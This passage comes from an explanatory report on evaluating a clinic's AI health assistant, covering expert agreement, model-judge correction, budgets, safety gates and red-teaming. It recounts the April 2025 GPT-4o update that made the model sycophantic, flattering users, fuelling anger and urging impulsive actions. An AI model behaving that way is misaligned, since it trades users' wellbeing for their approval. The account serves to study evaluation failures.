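Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time. Neither figure corrects for chance. The measure gives half credit when one grader names a winner and the other declares a tie, so two graders who picked winners by tossing coins would score 50%. The experts scored about 21 points above that level and the automated grader about 16, so the grader's agreement beyond chance was roughly a quarter lower. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that kappa and alpha, which correct for chance, suit these ordered verdicts less well. This isn't a strong reason to leave them out, because alpha has a version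 for ordered scales. The automated grader, which uses GPT-5, also agreed less with experts about the work of OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues recommend human experts and don't treat the grader as a full substitute.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value of AI work per unit of energy, used model judges to grade GDPval tasks. One judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%, which is too wide a range to tell whether the judge is as good as an expert.

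### How far experts agree

| Judges | What they judged | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten physicians | Whether short answers to German exam-style questions were correct | Mean kappa between pairs | 0.61 |
| The same physicians | How difficult the questions were | Alpha | 0.21 |
| Three maternal-health clinicians | Correctness of chatbot answers | Weighted kappa | 0.45 |
| The same clinicians | Fit with local language and customs | Weighted kappa | 0.37 |
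| The same clinicians | Quality of communication | Weighted kappa | 0.14 |
| Computer science researchers | Which of two research ideas was better overall | Alpha | 0.61 |

These figures come from different tasks and measures, so small differences between them mean little. The ten physicians had an easier job than most reviewers because the answers were short and the physicians could see a reference answer. Physicians who applied HealthBench's criteria to whole conversations agreed less.

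The communication figure is so low partly because the scores hardly varied. The clinicians used a three-point scale and gave most answers good marks, which lowers kappa just as a rare "fail" label does. On communication, 72% of scores were within half a point of the other clinicians' average. Still, a kappa of 0.14 means one clinician's opinion of an answer's tone or clarity is a poor predictor of another's, so the clinic should ask its patients about tone and clarity instead.

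In *Ideation Arena*, the researchers chose the same verdict only 56.8% of the time, which seems low for an alpha of 0.61. This is probably because Chen and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each side, so a disagreement between "A wins" and "tie" lowers alpha much less than one between "A wins" and "B wins".

Agreement also depends on whether an individual is compared with another individual or with a group. Kappa between individual physicians was 0.61, but it rose to 0.71 when Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the others, because a majority is steadier than one person. Their best model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.69 with the physicians' majority. This is slightly worse than the 0.71 for physicians, which is the fair comparison. Comparing it with 0.61 would make the model look better than a physician.

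### Why averaged ratings look more reliable

Suppose clinicians score each reply. Part of the variation in one clinician's scores reflects real differences between replies, with variance $T$, and the rest is that clinician's personal error, with variance $E$. The reliability of one clinician's scores is $r = T/(T+E)$. If the clinic averages the scores of $k$ clinicians whose errors are independent, $T$ stays the same and the error variance falls to $E/k$. The reliability of the average is therefore

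$$R_k = \frac{T}{T + E/k} = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which the table applies to three of the figures above. It is only approximate for the physicians' plain kappa, which compares labels instead of scores.

| Agreement between single raters | Average of three | Average of five | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (communication) | 0.33 | 0.45 | 25 |
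| 0.45 (correctness, maternal health) | 0.71 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.61 (correctness, exam questions) | 0.82 | 0.89 | 3 |

The same clinicians can have a reliability of 0.45 or 0.80, depending on whether the figure is for one clinician's scores or the average of five. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) had five senior experts score diagnoses and prescriptions from 16 models and 60 physicians. They report reliabilities between 0.75 and 0.94 for the average of all five experts. Converting these figures to the reliability of a single expert gives about 0.37 to 0.76. A clinic that hired one expert because of the published figures would get much less reliable scores than it expected.

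Reliability also depends on how much the work under review varies in quality. For prescriptions, the experts' reliability was 0.90 on the models' reports but 0.67 on the physicians'. Some of the models were very bad, and one gave the same diagnosis in 42 of 60 cases. Experts can easily agree that such a model is worse than a good one, but they may find it much harder to tell two competent assistants apart.

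Averaging experts' scores doesn't remove errors they share. The panel gave the best models high, consistent scores, above those of the practising physicians, but this didn't rule out problems with the prescriptions. When Xie and colleagues analysed the prescriptions separately, they found that the models tended to prescribe more ingredients and higher total doses than physicians did. Some prescriptions included substances from protected or endangered animals, such as pangolin scales.

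### Experts compared with crowdworkers

If experts disagree this much, the clinic might wonder whether cheaper lay reviewers would give the same result. *Whose Gold?* (by Anik Jha, not the Jha of the maternal-health study) tests this most directly. Its two experts disagreed so often that the result depends heavily on how an analyst combines their votes. Depending on the rule for split votes, the experts and the crowd named opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of the 10,461 comparisons.

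Jha avoided this problem by looking only at the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. Even on these clearest items, the two groups disagreed 23.6% of the time. In most of those cases one group declared a tie, but on 9.2% of the items the groups chose opposite winners.

Expertise may not explain all of that difference. Jha repeated the analysis on 246 items from MT-Bench, comparing the benchmark's authors with recruited experts, and the two groups named opposite winners on 8.5% of the items. Two knowledgeable groups therefore differed about as much as experts and crowdworkers did. The study also doesn't show which group was right, because the comparisons have no answer key.

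Despite these differences, each pair of groups ranked its six models in the same order. Part of the reason is that the models were far enough apart. In the larger dataset, switching from experts to crowdworkers typically moved a model's win rate by 1.9 points, and the gap between two models by 2.6 points (both are standard deviations). If these changes follow a normal distribution, the chance that two neighbouring models swap places is

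$$P(\text{swap}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\text{gap}}{2.6}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The closest pair was 0.8 points apart, which gives a 38% chance of swapping. With ten models spread evenly over the same range, neighbours would be 2.2 points apart. Each of the nine neighbouring pairs would then have a 20% chance of swapping, and the chance of at least one swap would be $1 - 0.80^9$, which gives Jha's estimate of about 0.86. With 20 models it would be almost certain.

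These are rough estimates from six models. Jha gives a 28% chance of any change in the six-model ranking, which can't be right if one pair alone has a 38% chance of changing order. The 28% comes from resampling the data and from a calculation that assumes evenly spaced models. With the real gaps between models, the same calculation gives about 60%. The error makes the identical rankings look more likely than they were, so correcting it strengthens the warning about longer rankings.

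Jha also tested three model judges, and all three agreed more with the crowd than with the experts. The differences were 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points on items where a judge gave the same verdict in both orders. On all items they were only 2.2 to 4.3 points, and for two of the judges the confidence interval reached zero. Other choices had larger effects. For example, when only the output format changed, one judge matched its own earlier verdicts on just 47.2% of items. Jha suggests that the judges may have learned crowd preferences during training, but hasn't tested this. Anyone reporting that a judge "agrees with humans" should therefore specify whether those humans were experts or crowd workers.

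### Whether disagreement undermines the standard

If qualified people disagree so often, expert review may measure their opinions rather than a professional standard. This is a strong objection when a decision depends on one verdict. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If the clinic turned down an assistant because one doctor failed one borderline reply, the decision might have been different with another doctor.

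The objection is weaker against results from many cases. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of the human changes that their projects had once accepted, but judged that about 85% of those changes were at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. They seem to have disagreed mostly about how good a change must be to be accepted. When METR applied this looser standard to both human and model changes, the models still scored only about half as well as they had on the automatic tests. In *Ideation Arena*, rankings based on a random half of the researchers had an average correlation of 0.98 with the full ranking.

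Replacing the experts with a single model judge would hide their disagreement without resolving it. The judge would give one verdict per reply, but some clinicians would still object, and the clinic would learn of their objections later, perhaps through a patient's complaint.

The objection does hold when an average hides two opposing views. Ten clinicians might score a reply that sends a low-risk patient to hospital, with five giving it 1 out of 3 because the visit is unnecessary and five giving it 3 because the assistant took no chances. The average is 2, although none of them thinks the reply is mediocre. A second panel would probably produce a similar average, and adding more clinicians would only make that misleading figure more precise. The clinic has to decide how much unnecessary care it will accept to avoid missing an emergency, write that into its standard, and ask the reviewers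 to judge the reply again. If they still split, the clinic should count the reply as unresolved. An assistant with many unresolved replies about possible emergencies isn't ready to offer to patients, even if its average score is good.

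## Dividing a budget between cost, reliability and coverage

Suppose the clinic has $20,000. If two clinicians reviewed every reply, the clinic would run out of money long before answering its four questions. It can spend the money on repeat judgements, which make its answers more reliable, or on more messages, attacks and criteria, which improve coverage. How much of either it can buy depends on the price of a judgement, and published prices are easy to misread.

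### What a judgement costs

Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, paid crowdworkers to judge answers that people and models had written from search results. They collected 47,320 pairwise judgements for $3,672.54, including fees and a pilot, or about 8 cents each. Another 1,645 judgements of single answers cost $204.75, or about 12 cents each. Workers made seven judgements about each pair or single answer they read, so one worker reading one pair cost about 54 cents, and one worker reading a single answer about 87 cents. At these rates, a clinic that budgeted 8 cents for a patient to read two replies could afford only a seventh of the votes it expected.

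Model judges are much cheaper. GPT-4o made 10,556 of the same pairwise judgements for $44.70, or about 0.4 cents each. For *JudgeLM* (2023), 100,000 GPT-4 judgements cost about $4,000, or 4 cents each. *Who Drifted* (2026) gives prices of about 0.16 cents per judgement for a strong judge and 0.02 cents for a cheap one. Its prices assume about 600 input tokens and 30 output tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write), so judging a long conversation against a long rubric would cost more.

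Expert prices depend even more on the unit. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) paid three legal experts $221 to score 50 instances for *LEXRUBRIC*, a benchmark of Chinese legal questions, or about $1.50 per instance per expert. An instance is one question, but the experts scored replies from six models. If the fee covered all six, each reply cost about 25 cents per expert. The questions have 19 criteria on average, so each yes-or-no decision would then have cost about a cent.

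Writing the rubrics cost far more than applying them. Three experts worked on each of 872 questions, at $44.10 to $73.50 per expert per question, for a total of about $154,000, or $177 a question. At that price, individual rubrics for 200 patient messages would cost the clinic about $35,000. The clinic can avoid most of this expense by having its own staff write one general rubric to use for every message.

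The prizes in Gray Swan's two red-teaming competitions came to roughly 10 and 15 cents per attempt, excluding the cost of running the competitions, and most attempts won nothing. A hired tester who charges $100 an hour and needs five minutes per attempt costs about $8 per attempt. Long expert tasks cost even more. Comparisons in GDPval took more than an hour each, so at the same hourly rate, its 1,980 comparisons per model would cost about $200,000.

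These prices cannot be compared directly, because their units range from one questionnaire answer to an hour of professional work. The clinic should convert each quote into the cost of one finished verdict on one reply, including any repeat judgements the verdict needs.

Cheap judgements may also provide very little information. GPT-4o's judgements cost about one eighteenth as much as the crowd's, but their agreement with the crowd's (Krippendorff's alpha) was only about 0.10. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer judge might do better. After Gienapp and colleagues removed the least competent crowdworkers, alpha among crowdworkers rose from 0.19 to 0.41 for pairs and was 0.21 for single answers. Some of the rise was inevitable, because the method infers competence largely from agreement with other workers.

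Paying for experts doesn't always improve reliability. In one study, about a fifth of the pairs were so similar that crowd workers couldn't agree on a winner for most of the questions. When three of the researchers judged 30 of these pairs themselves, their agreement was also very low (alpha = 0.03).

### The four methods compared

In the table, (m) marks a measured or published figure and (e) an estimate.

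| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric | Red-teaming | Expert review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per judgement | 54 cents for a crowdworker to read a pair (m) | 87 cents for a crowdworker to read an answer (m); $1.50 per legal question per expert (m); under 5 cents per reply for a model judge (e) | 10–15 cents in prizes per attempt (m); $8 for a hired tester (e) | $20 per short reply (e); $100 or more per long task (e) |
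| Fixed cost | Low: a voting page and a set of messages (e) | $177 per question for specialist rubrics (m); much less for one general rubric (e) | Medium: goals, success criteria and logging (e) | Medium: recruitment and calibration (e) |
| Reliability | Alpha 0.41 for screened crowdworkers (m) | Alpha 0.21 for crowd scores (m); kappa 0.59 between a model judge and legal experts (m) | High for a saved failure that testers can reproduce, low for a rate from few attempts (e) | Kappa from 0.14 to 0.61 between clinicians, depending on the question (m) |
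| Coverage of inputs | High, because votes are cheap (e) | High with a model judge (e) | Low for ordinary messages (e) | Low, because reviews are expensive (e) |
| Coverage of failure types | Low: only faults that voters notice (e) | Medium: only faults on the list (e) | High for failures that attackers can provoke (e) | High for faults that need expertise, low for rare ones (e) |
| Coverage of quality dimensions | Low: usually one overall verdict (e) | High: one result per criterion (e) | Low: usually only harm (e) | Medium: whatever the reviewers are qualified to judge (e) |

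The fixed costs matter more if the clinic plans to repeat the evaluation. It can reuse a rubric on every new version of an assistant, but needs new expert reviews each time. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, warns that such a study becomes harder to extend to newer models as the organisation loses access to the original experts. New experts would also produce different results. The clinic should therefore keep a few dozen old replies with their verdicts and ask any new reviewers to judge them too. It can then check whether lower scores are due to stricter reviewers or a worse assistant.

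### Correcting a model judge with a small expert sample

The clinic can combine cheap, biased verdicts with expensive, better ones by using prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. A model judges a large number of replies, experts judge a small random sample of them, and the clinic uses the sample to estimate how far the model's pass rate is from the experts'.

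Suppose the model judge passes 82% of 5,000 replies from assistant B. Two clinicians review 200 of those replies, and a third settles any disagreements. On the 200, the judge passes 80% and the clinicians pass 72%, so the judge is 8 points too generous. The corrected estimate is

$$0.82 + (0.72 - 0.80) = 0.74$$

The margin of error depends on how often the judge and the clinicians disagree. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give a formula for the variance, which leads to a 95% margin of

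$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_J^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_D^2}{n}}$$

Here $N$ is the 5,000 replies and $n$ is the 200. The variance of the judge's verdicts, $\sigma_J^2$, is $0.82 \times 0.18 \approx 0.148$. The variance of the difference between the two verdicts on a reply is $\sigma_D^2$. If the judge and the clinicians differ on 14% of the 200 replies, this is $0.14 - 0.08^2 \approx 0.134$, and the margin is

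$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.148}{5000} + \frac{0.134}{200}} \approx 0.052$$

The estimate is therefore 74%, give or take 5.2 points. Without the judge, the clinicians' verdicts would give 72%, give or take 6.2. (The formula treats the 200 and the 5,000 as separate samples, but their overlap makes almost no difference here.)

The gain is modest because the 200 expert verdicts still account for about 96% of the remaining variance. More model verdicts would give a more precise estimate of the judge's average verdict, but not of how often it is wrong. Even with unlimited model verdicts, the margin would fall to 5.1 points. But without the judge, the clinic would need about 290 expert-reviewed replies to reach a margin of 5.2 points. At $40 per reply for two reviews, the extra 90 would cost about $3,600, while the judge's run costs $250.

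The gain grows when the judge and the experts disagree less. If they differed on 5% of replies and the judge was 3 points too generous, the margin would be about 3.3 points. The model judge in LexRubric disagreed with legal experts on about 21% of decisions. At that rate, and with the clinic's pass rates, this correction would be slightly less precise than using the experts alone.

A tuned version avoids that problem by applying only part of the correction when the judge is a poor guide. For the clinic, the best weight is about 0.69. The estimate becomes 73.4% and the margin 4.9 points. The most that tuning can achieve depends on $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between the judge's and the experts' verdicts, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. With unlimited model verdicts, the judge multiplies the value of the expert sample by $1/(1-\rho^2)$:

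| $\rho^2$ | Number of expert verdicts that 200 are worth | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 6.2 |
| 0.2 | 250 | 5.6 |
| 0.4 | 333 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 4.4 |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 2.8 |

The clinic's judge has a $\rho^2$ of about 0.40. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used simulations to derive a rule of thumb that a judge is worth using at 0.4 or above and too poor to use below 0.2. His software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15 human labels.

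Dorner and colleagues proved that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no method of this kind can make the expert sample worth more than one twice its size. They found larger gains only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. Those models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models were tested. The proof suggests that the clinic shouldn't expect a large saving if its assistant is as capable as the judge.

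### Why the clinic shouldn't skip the correction

The judge's uncorrected 82% looks more precise, with a margin of 1.1 points from 5,000 verdicts, but its range of about 81% to 83% lies entirely above the corrected interval. Arawjo warns that statistical tests on raw judge scores produce too many false findings, even when the judge agrees well with people. In one of his examples, a judge with "substantial agreement" would have led a researcher to publish a false result.

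The clinic's judge agrees with the clinicians on 86% of replies, so its pass rate could be up to 14 points too high or too low. If the rate were 14 points too high for one assistant and 14 points too low for the other, it could reverse a true difference of almost 28 points. The clinic therefore needs expert verdicts on both assistants to compare their corrected scores.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, are more pessimistic about how many human labels model judges can save. They tested 56 combinations of a judge and an evaluated model on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, and only six needed fewer human labels than checking a random sample of answers directly. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, none did. One judge correctly graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as a direct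 check. GPT-5.5 got about 81% of the questions right, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

These results don't apply directly to prediction-powered inference, because Choi and colleagues used the error-rate correction that the clinic applied to its rubric judge. That correction uses human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, not to estimate the pass rate directly. The clinic's figures imply that the judge wrongly passed 22 of the 56 replies that the clinicians failed, and wrongly failed 6 of the 144 that they passed. The correction would therefore give a pass rate of 75.5% with a margin of about 7.3 points, which is worse than using the experts alone. The correction is still useful when the clinic has deliberately collected extra failures to test the judge, because that sample no longer has the same mix of replies as real use.

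Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample, or one with known selection probabilities so the analyst can correct for them. As with the rubric judge, the clinic needs new verdicts if it has used the first ones to improve the judge's prompt. The method can also combine human and model votes in a pairwise comparison, but *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions assume earlier votes don't influence which pairs people see next.

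### Spending the clinic's $20,000

The clinic's budget below assumes that patients vote on both assistants and that testers attack both. To save money, the clinicians and the model judge assess only assistant B, which is ahead in the patients' votes. The budget excludes the time the clinic's own staff spend writing the rubric and organising the work. Fifty cents per vote is close to what Gienapp and colleagues paid for one worker to read a pair. The other rates are assumptions.

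| Item | Cost | What it buys | What is left after halving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 patient votes at $0.50 | $1,200 | An 80% chance of detecting a 52.9% preference | A 51% chance |
| 200 replies, with two clinicians at $20 a review | $8,000 | B's rate of sound advice to within 5.2 points, with the judge's help | 7.2 points |
| 80 red-team hours at $100 | $8,000 | 12 attempts at each of 40 goals on each assistant | 6 attempts |
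| Model judge on 5,000 replies | $250 | The same 5.2-point margin, with the clinicians' help | 5.3 points |
| Adjudication | $2,550 | 127 extra readings at $20 | 63 readings |

Votes are the easiest item to cut, since 200 are enough to detect a preference that would change the clinic's decision. Cutting them to 200 saves only $1,100, which would pay for 27 more double-reviewed replies or 11 hours of red-teaming.

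Halving the judge's run barely changes the margin, but the clinic would have fewer replies in which to look for rare failures. A square-root rule in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) helps divide money between a cheap judge and an expensive one. Applied to the clinic, with $c_J$ for the cost of a model verdict (5 cents) and $c_E$ for the cost of two expert reviews ($40), the best ratio is

$$\frac{n}{N} = \sqrt{\frac{c_J\,\sigma_D^2}{c_E\,\sigma_J^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.134}{40 \times 0.148}} \approx 0.034$$

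The clinic's experts review 4% of the replies that the judge scores, which is already close to the best share. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, the expensive judge was a stronger model that cost only about 16 times as much as the cheap one, so the best share was higher, at about 17%, but the study used 5% to save money.

If the clinic halves the red-team hours, it can keep all 40 goals and make six attempts at each, or keep 12 attempts per goal and drop half the goals. If one attempt in 20 would expose a particular weakness, 12 attempts have a 46% chance of finding it and six have a 26% chance. Dropping goals would leave some kinds of harm untested. The full 80 hours allow only 12 attempts per goal, not the 20 in the clinic's original plan, which would cost about $13,300.

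The money for adjudication is easy to underestimate. If the clinicians disagree on 13% of the 200 replies, a third reviewer must read those 26. That leaves about 100 readings, enough for two clinicians to check 50 apparent red-team successes. With half the adjudication money, they could check only 18, and the clinic wouldn't know how many of the other apparent successes were the judge's errors.

The expert review involves the clearest trade-off between reliability and coverage. The same $8,000 would cover 400 replies if one clinician reviewed each, which would reduce the margin for the experts alone from 6.2 to 4.4 points. But the clinic couldn't measure how often its clinicians disagree, and nobody would catch a reviewer's mistake. A sensible compromise is to have two clinicians review each of 100 replies and one clinician review each of another 200. That also takes 400 reviews and gives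 a margin of about 5.1 points.

Random sampling also covers few emergencies, the messages that matter most. If 2% of messages are about emergencies, the 200 replies will include only about four of them. A nurse could pick out the roughly 100 emergencies among the 5,000 messages, and the clinic could reserve 50 of the 200 reviews for them. If B plays down a quarter of emergencies, 50 reviews would measure that rate to within about 12 points. The clinic would then estimate the overall rate by weighting emergencies and other messages by their real shares. The experts' margin would widen from 6.2 to 7.0 points, a small enough loss of precision to accept for learning how B handles emergencies.

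Choi and colleagues divided GPT-5.5's answers into groups by the model's stated confidence and checked 200 of them. The typical error was 2.46 points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size, but 4.56 points when they took equal numbers from each. The clinic should therefore oversample a small group only when it needs a separate result for that group.

The clinic may not need all 200 reviews. Suppose the director requires at least 90% of B's advice to be sound, and only 36 of the first 50 replies pass. The true rate is then probably between 58% and 83%, so B has almost certainly failed. The clinic should plan this check in advance, because checking after every reply would increase the risk of stopping on an unlucky run. Stopping after 50 replies would save $6,000, enough to pay two clinicians to review 150 replies from assistant A.

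## Combining the methods and acting when they disagree

The clinic's evaluation will produce votes, rubric scores, red-team conversations and clinicians' verdicts, some of which may conflict. For example, patients may prefer an assistant that the clinicians reject. Such conflicts are easier to settle if the clinic decides beforehand what order to use the methods in and which results can rule out an assistant.

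### A working order

The clinic should begin with red-teaming and expert reading, because these methods can find faults nobody has thought of. Suppose testers discover that B plays down chest pain when a relative has dismissed it, and a clinician confirms that the advice is dangerous. The clinic then writes a criterion ("gives the same urgency whether or not somebody else has dismissed the symptom") and collects 50 pairs of messages that differ only in the relative's remark. A model judge can now repeat the test on every new version in minutes, although finding the fault may have taken a skilled tester an afternoon.

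Clinicians then check a random sample of the judge's verdicts. If they find a reply that meets every criterion but would still harm someone, the clinic adds a criterion and runs the test again. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), on a trial of generative AI testing in Singapore, supports this step, concluding that model judges need human calibration and that human experts are critical at every stage of testing. Schwartz and colleagues also recommend repeating red-teaming periodically, because an update can introduce new weaknesses or undo earlier fixes.

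Pairwise comparison comes last, to choose among the assistants that have passed the other checks. Under the clinic's $20,000 budget, patients vote before the clinicians read anything, but their votes only determine which assistant the clinic examines first. B's win rate can't make up for a failed check. If B fails, the clinic has to examine A, and it may end up offering neither.

### Gating before ranking

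A gate is a minimum standard that an assistant must meet before its other qualities count. Suppose the votes had gone the other way and patients preferred A, but A also made more dangerous errors:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes won | 58% | 42% |
| Conversations with a dangerous error | 3% | 0.2% |
| Dangerous errors in a million conversations | 30,000 | 2,000 |
| Average of votes won and error-free conversations | 77.5% | 70.9% |

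The average favours A by almost seven points because 97% and 99.8% are so close on a percentage scale. Over a million conversations, choosing A would produce 28,000 more dangerous errors. It would also give patients the reply they prefer 160,000 more times (580,000 against 420,000), or about 5.7 times for each extra error. A weighted average therefore favours A unless one dangerous error counts for more than about 5.7 preferences, which requires giving safety more than about 85% of the weight. Hardly anyone who chose equal weights would defend accepting 28,000 more dangerous errors in exchange for 160,000 more preferred replies.

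Changing the weights so that one error counts as much as a thousand preferences would also give the right answer, but preferences would then matter only between assistants with almost the same error rate. A gate produces much the same result and is easier to explain. Weighted averages still make sense for qualities that people would willingly trade off, such as warmth and brevity.

The clinic has to choose the limit itself. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, a framework from Google, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) reject universal cutoffs and argue that clinical and development teams should set passing thresholds together for each stage of a product, according to its clinical risk. The clinic could start from the error rate of its telephone line, since patients would otherwise use that. It also needs a limit on unnecessary emergency referrals.

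A gate requires a large sample when the limit is low. Suppose the clinic wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of conversations contain a dangerous error. A sample of 600 conversations is enough only if none of them contains such an error. But B, whose true rate is 0.2%, would fail this test about 70% of the time. With about 2,100 conversations, the clinic could allow up to five errors, and B would pass about three times in four. A model judge can flag suspicious conversations for clinicians to read, as long as they also read a random sample of the rest.

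### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after user tests and expert testing had given conflicting results. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

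The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable replies.

Before launch, OpenAI ran automatic evaluations, safety checks and A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Experienced staff also spent time talking to it, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, a risk OpenAI had been discussing for a while, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. No evaluation in the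 release process measured sycophancy. Research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was under way but not yet part of that process.

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few subjective objections. It went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model's behaviour was a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement, adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over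 time.

The A/B tests may well have correctly measured what users liked in the short term. But they were a poor check on this update, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then used them as one measure of the update's success. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and testing. The expert testers were the only reviewers whose judgement didn't depend on users' approval.

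It is harder to say what OpenAI should have done with a remark as vague as "slightly off". In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, and a company that stopped for every such remark might never release anything. A short delay for measurement would have been reasonable. The testers could have marked the replies that bothered them, and someone could have turned the common fault into a criterion and scored the old and new versions on it. If the share of replies that validated a bad idea had risen from 5% to 15%, scoring about 140 replies from each version would have given an 80% chance of detecting the change.

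OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations and said that problems of behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, could now block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more influence, improve its automatic evaluations and A/B tests, offer some updates first to volunteers, and publish known limitations with each update. The change to launch decisions matters most, because even with better tests, OpenAI would still have needed a way to decide what to do when the testers and the users disagreed.

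### When a cheap screen decides what people see

Google's health framework and a 2026 competition for AI teachers both move from cheap methods to expensive ones. In the health framework, Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues start with multiple-choice benchmarks of medical knowledge. Developers then check model judges against experts' verdicts before using them to grade free-text replies against rubrics. Expert review comes last and is the most realistic method. It includes red-teaming, in which testers might use an emotional plea or pose as a doctor to get advice that the product shouldn't give.

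The framework uses these methods to evaluate accuracy, safety and usefulness, and repeats them as a company develops the base model, builds a product and monitors it after release. It starts from what users are trying to do, so when someone is checking symptoms, the main concern is whether the reply points out warning signs. The methods can run in sequence or in parallel, and findings from real use are used in further development. The paper reports no results of its own, so it doesn't show that this arrangement catches more failures than another.

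Counting red-teaming as expert work makes sense when only a clinician can recognise dangerous advice. But clinicians shouldn't be the only people who attack the system, because patients may think of approaches that clinicians don't. If experts review the system only at the end, the team may spend months improving its rubric score before learning that the rubric is missing a criterion. The clinic should have experts read a few dozen replies at the start, even if their full review comes later.

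The Teaching Monster Challenge used such a sequence. Each system had to make a complete teaching video from a topic and a description of a learner. *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers of judging. First, a model judge scored 1,612 videos from 77 teams on accuracy, logic, adaptation to the learner, and engagement. The ten highest-scoring systems went on to a crowd vote, in which 59 people made 246 pairwise comparisons. A panel of teachers, school principals and professors then ranked the three finalists.

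The judge and the crowd ranked the ten systems quite differently, with a rank correlation of −0.17. The judge's top two systems finished eighth and tenth with the crowd, and the crowd's winner was fourth with the judge. With only ten systems, the correlation could easily be moderately positive in a larger sample. The disagreement about the winner is clearer, since the crowd's Elo scores imply that its winner would beat the judge's first choice in about 75% of votes.

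Lin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to scores near the top of the scale. The ten systems' averages all lay between about 4.47 and 4.66 out of 5, and the paper calls such differences essentially random. The differences may be more repeatable than that, because each average came from 32 videos. The judge's scores typically varied by 0.14 points when it scored the same video several times, and averaging would cancel out most of that variation. The judge may have been consistently measuring small differences that voters didn't care about, in which case running it more often wouldn't help.

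Lin and colleagues conclude that the judge worked well as a screen because it removed clearly weak or off-topic videos. But people didn't vote on the 67 teams it eliminated, and one comparison suggests the screen may also have removed systems that voters would have liked. The organisers built a simple system that retrieved existing human-made videos. The judge gave it about 3.0 on average, a point below the average submission, mainly because the videos didn't fully cover the requested topic. Yet in head-to-head votes, the retrieved videos won 14 of 18 comparisons against the systems in second and fifth place. The judge may have been too strict about coverage, or the voters may not have noticed what was missing. An expert could settle this by checking those videos against the requested topics.

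The rubric also let good qualities make up for serious mistakes. It deducted 0.3 points for an uncorrected scientific error, while bonuses could raise the starting score of four by up to one point. A video with such an error could therefore still score 4.7 for accuracy, close to the winner's average of 4.72. About one video in six contained such an error. Organizers who wanted safe teaching material would need a separate pass/fail check for factual errors.

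The experts agreed with the crowd about the winner but swapped second and third place, which the crowd's votes hadn't separated. They agreed only modestly with one another, with a Kendall's W of 0.41 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Each subject had only three judges, and three judges who ranked at random would average 0.33. The final expert review decided the prizes, but it is weak evidence about which runner-up teaches better.

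Screening under the Google framework could have the same problem. The framework suggests that several AI checks could clear low-risk replies automatically and send doubtful ones to clinicians. If the checks clear 4,500 of the clinic's 5,000 replies and 1% of those are dangerous, 45 dangerous replies will never reach a clinician. Clinicians should therefore also read a random sample of the cleared replies.

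### When the methods run side by side

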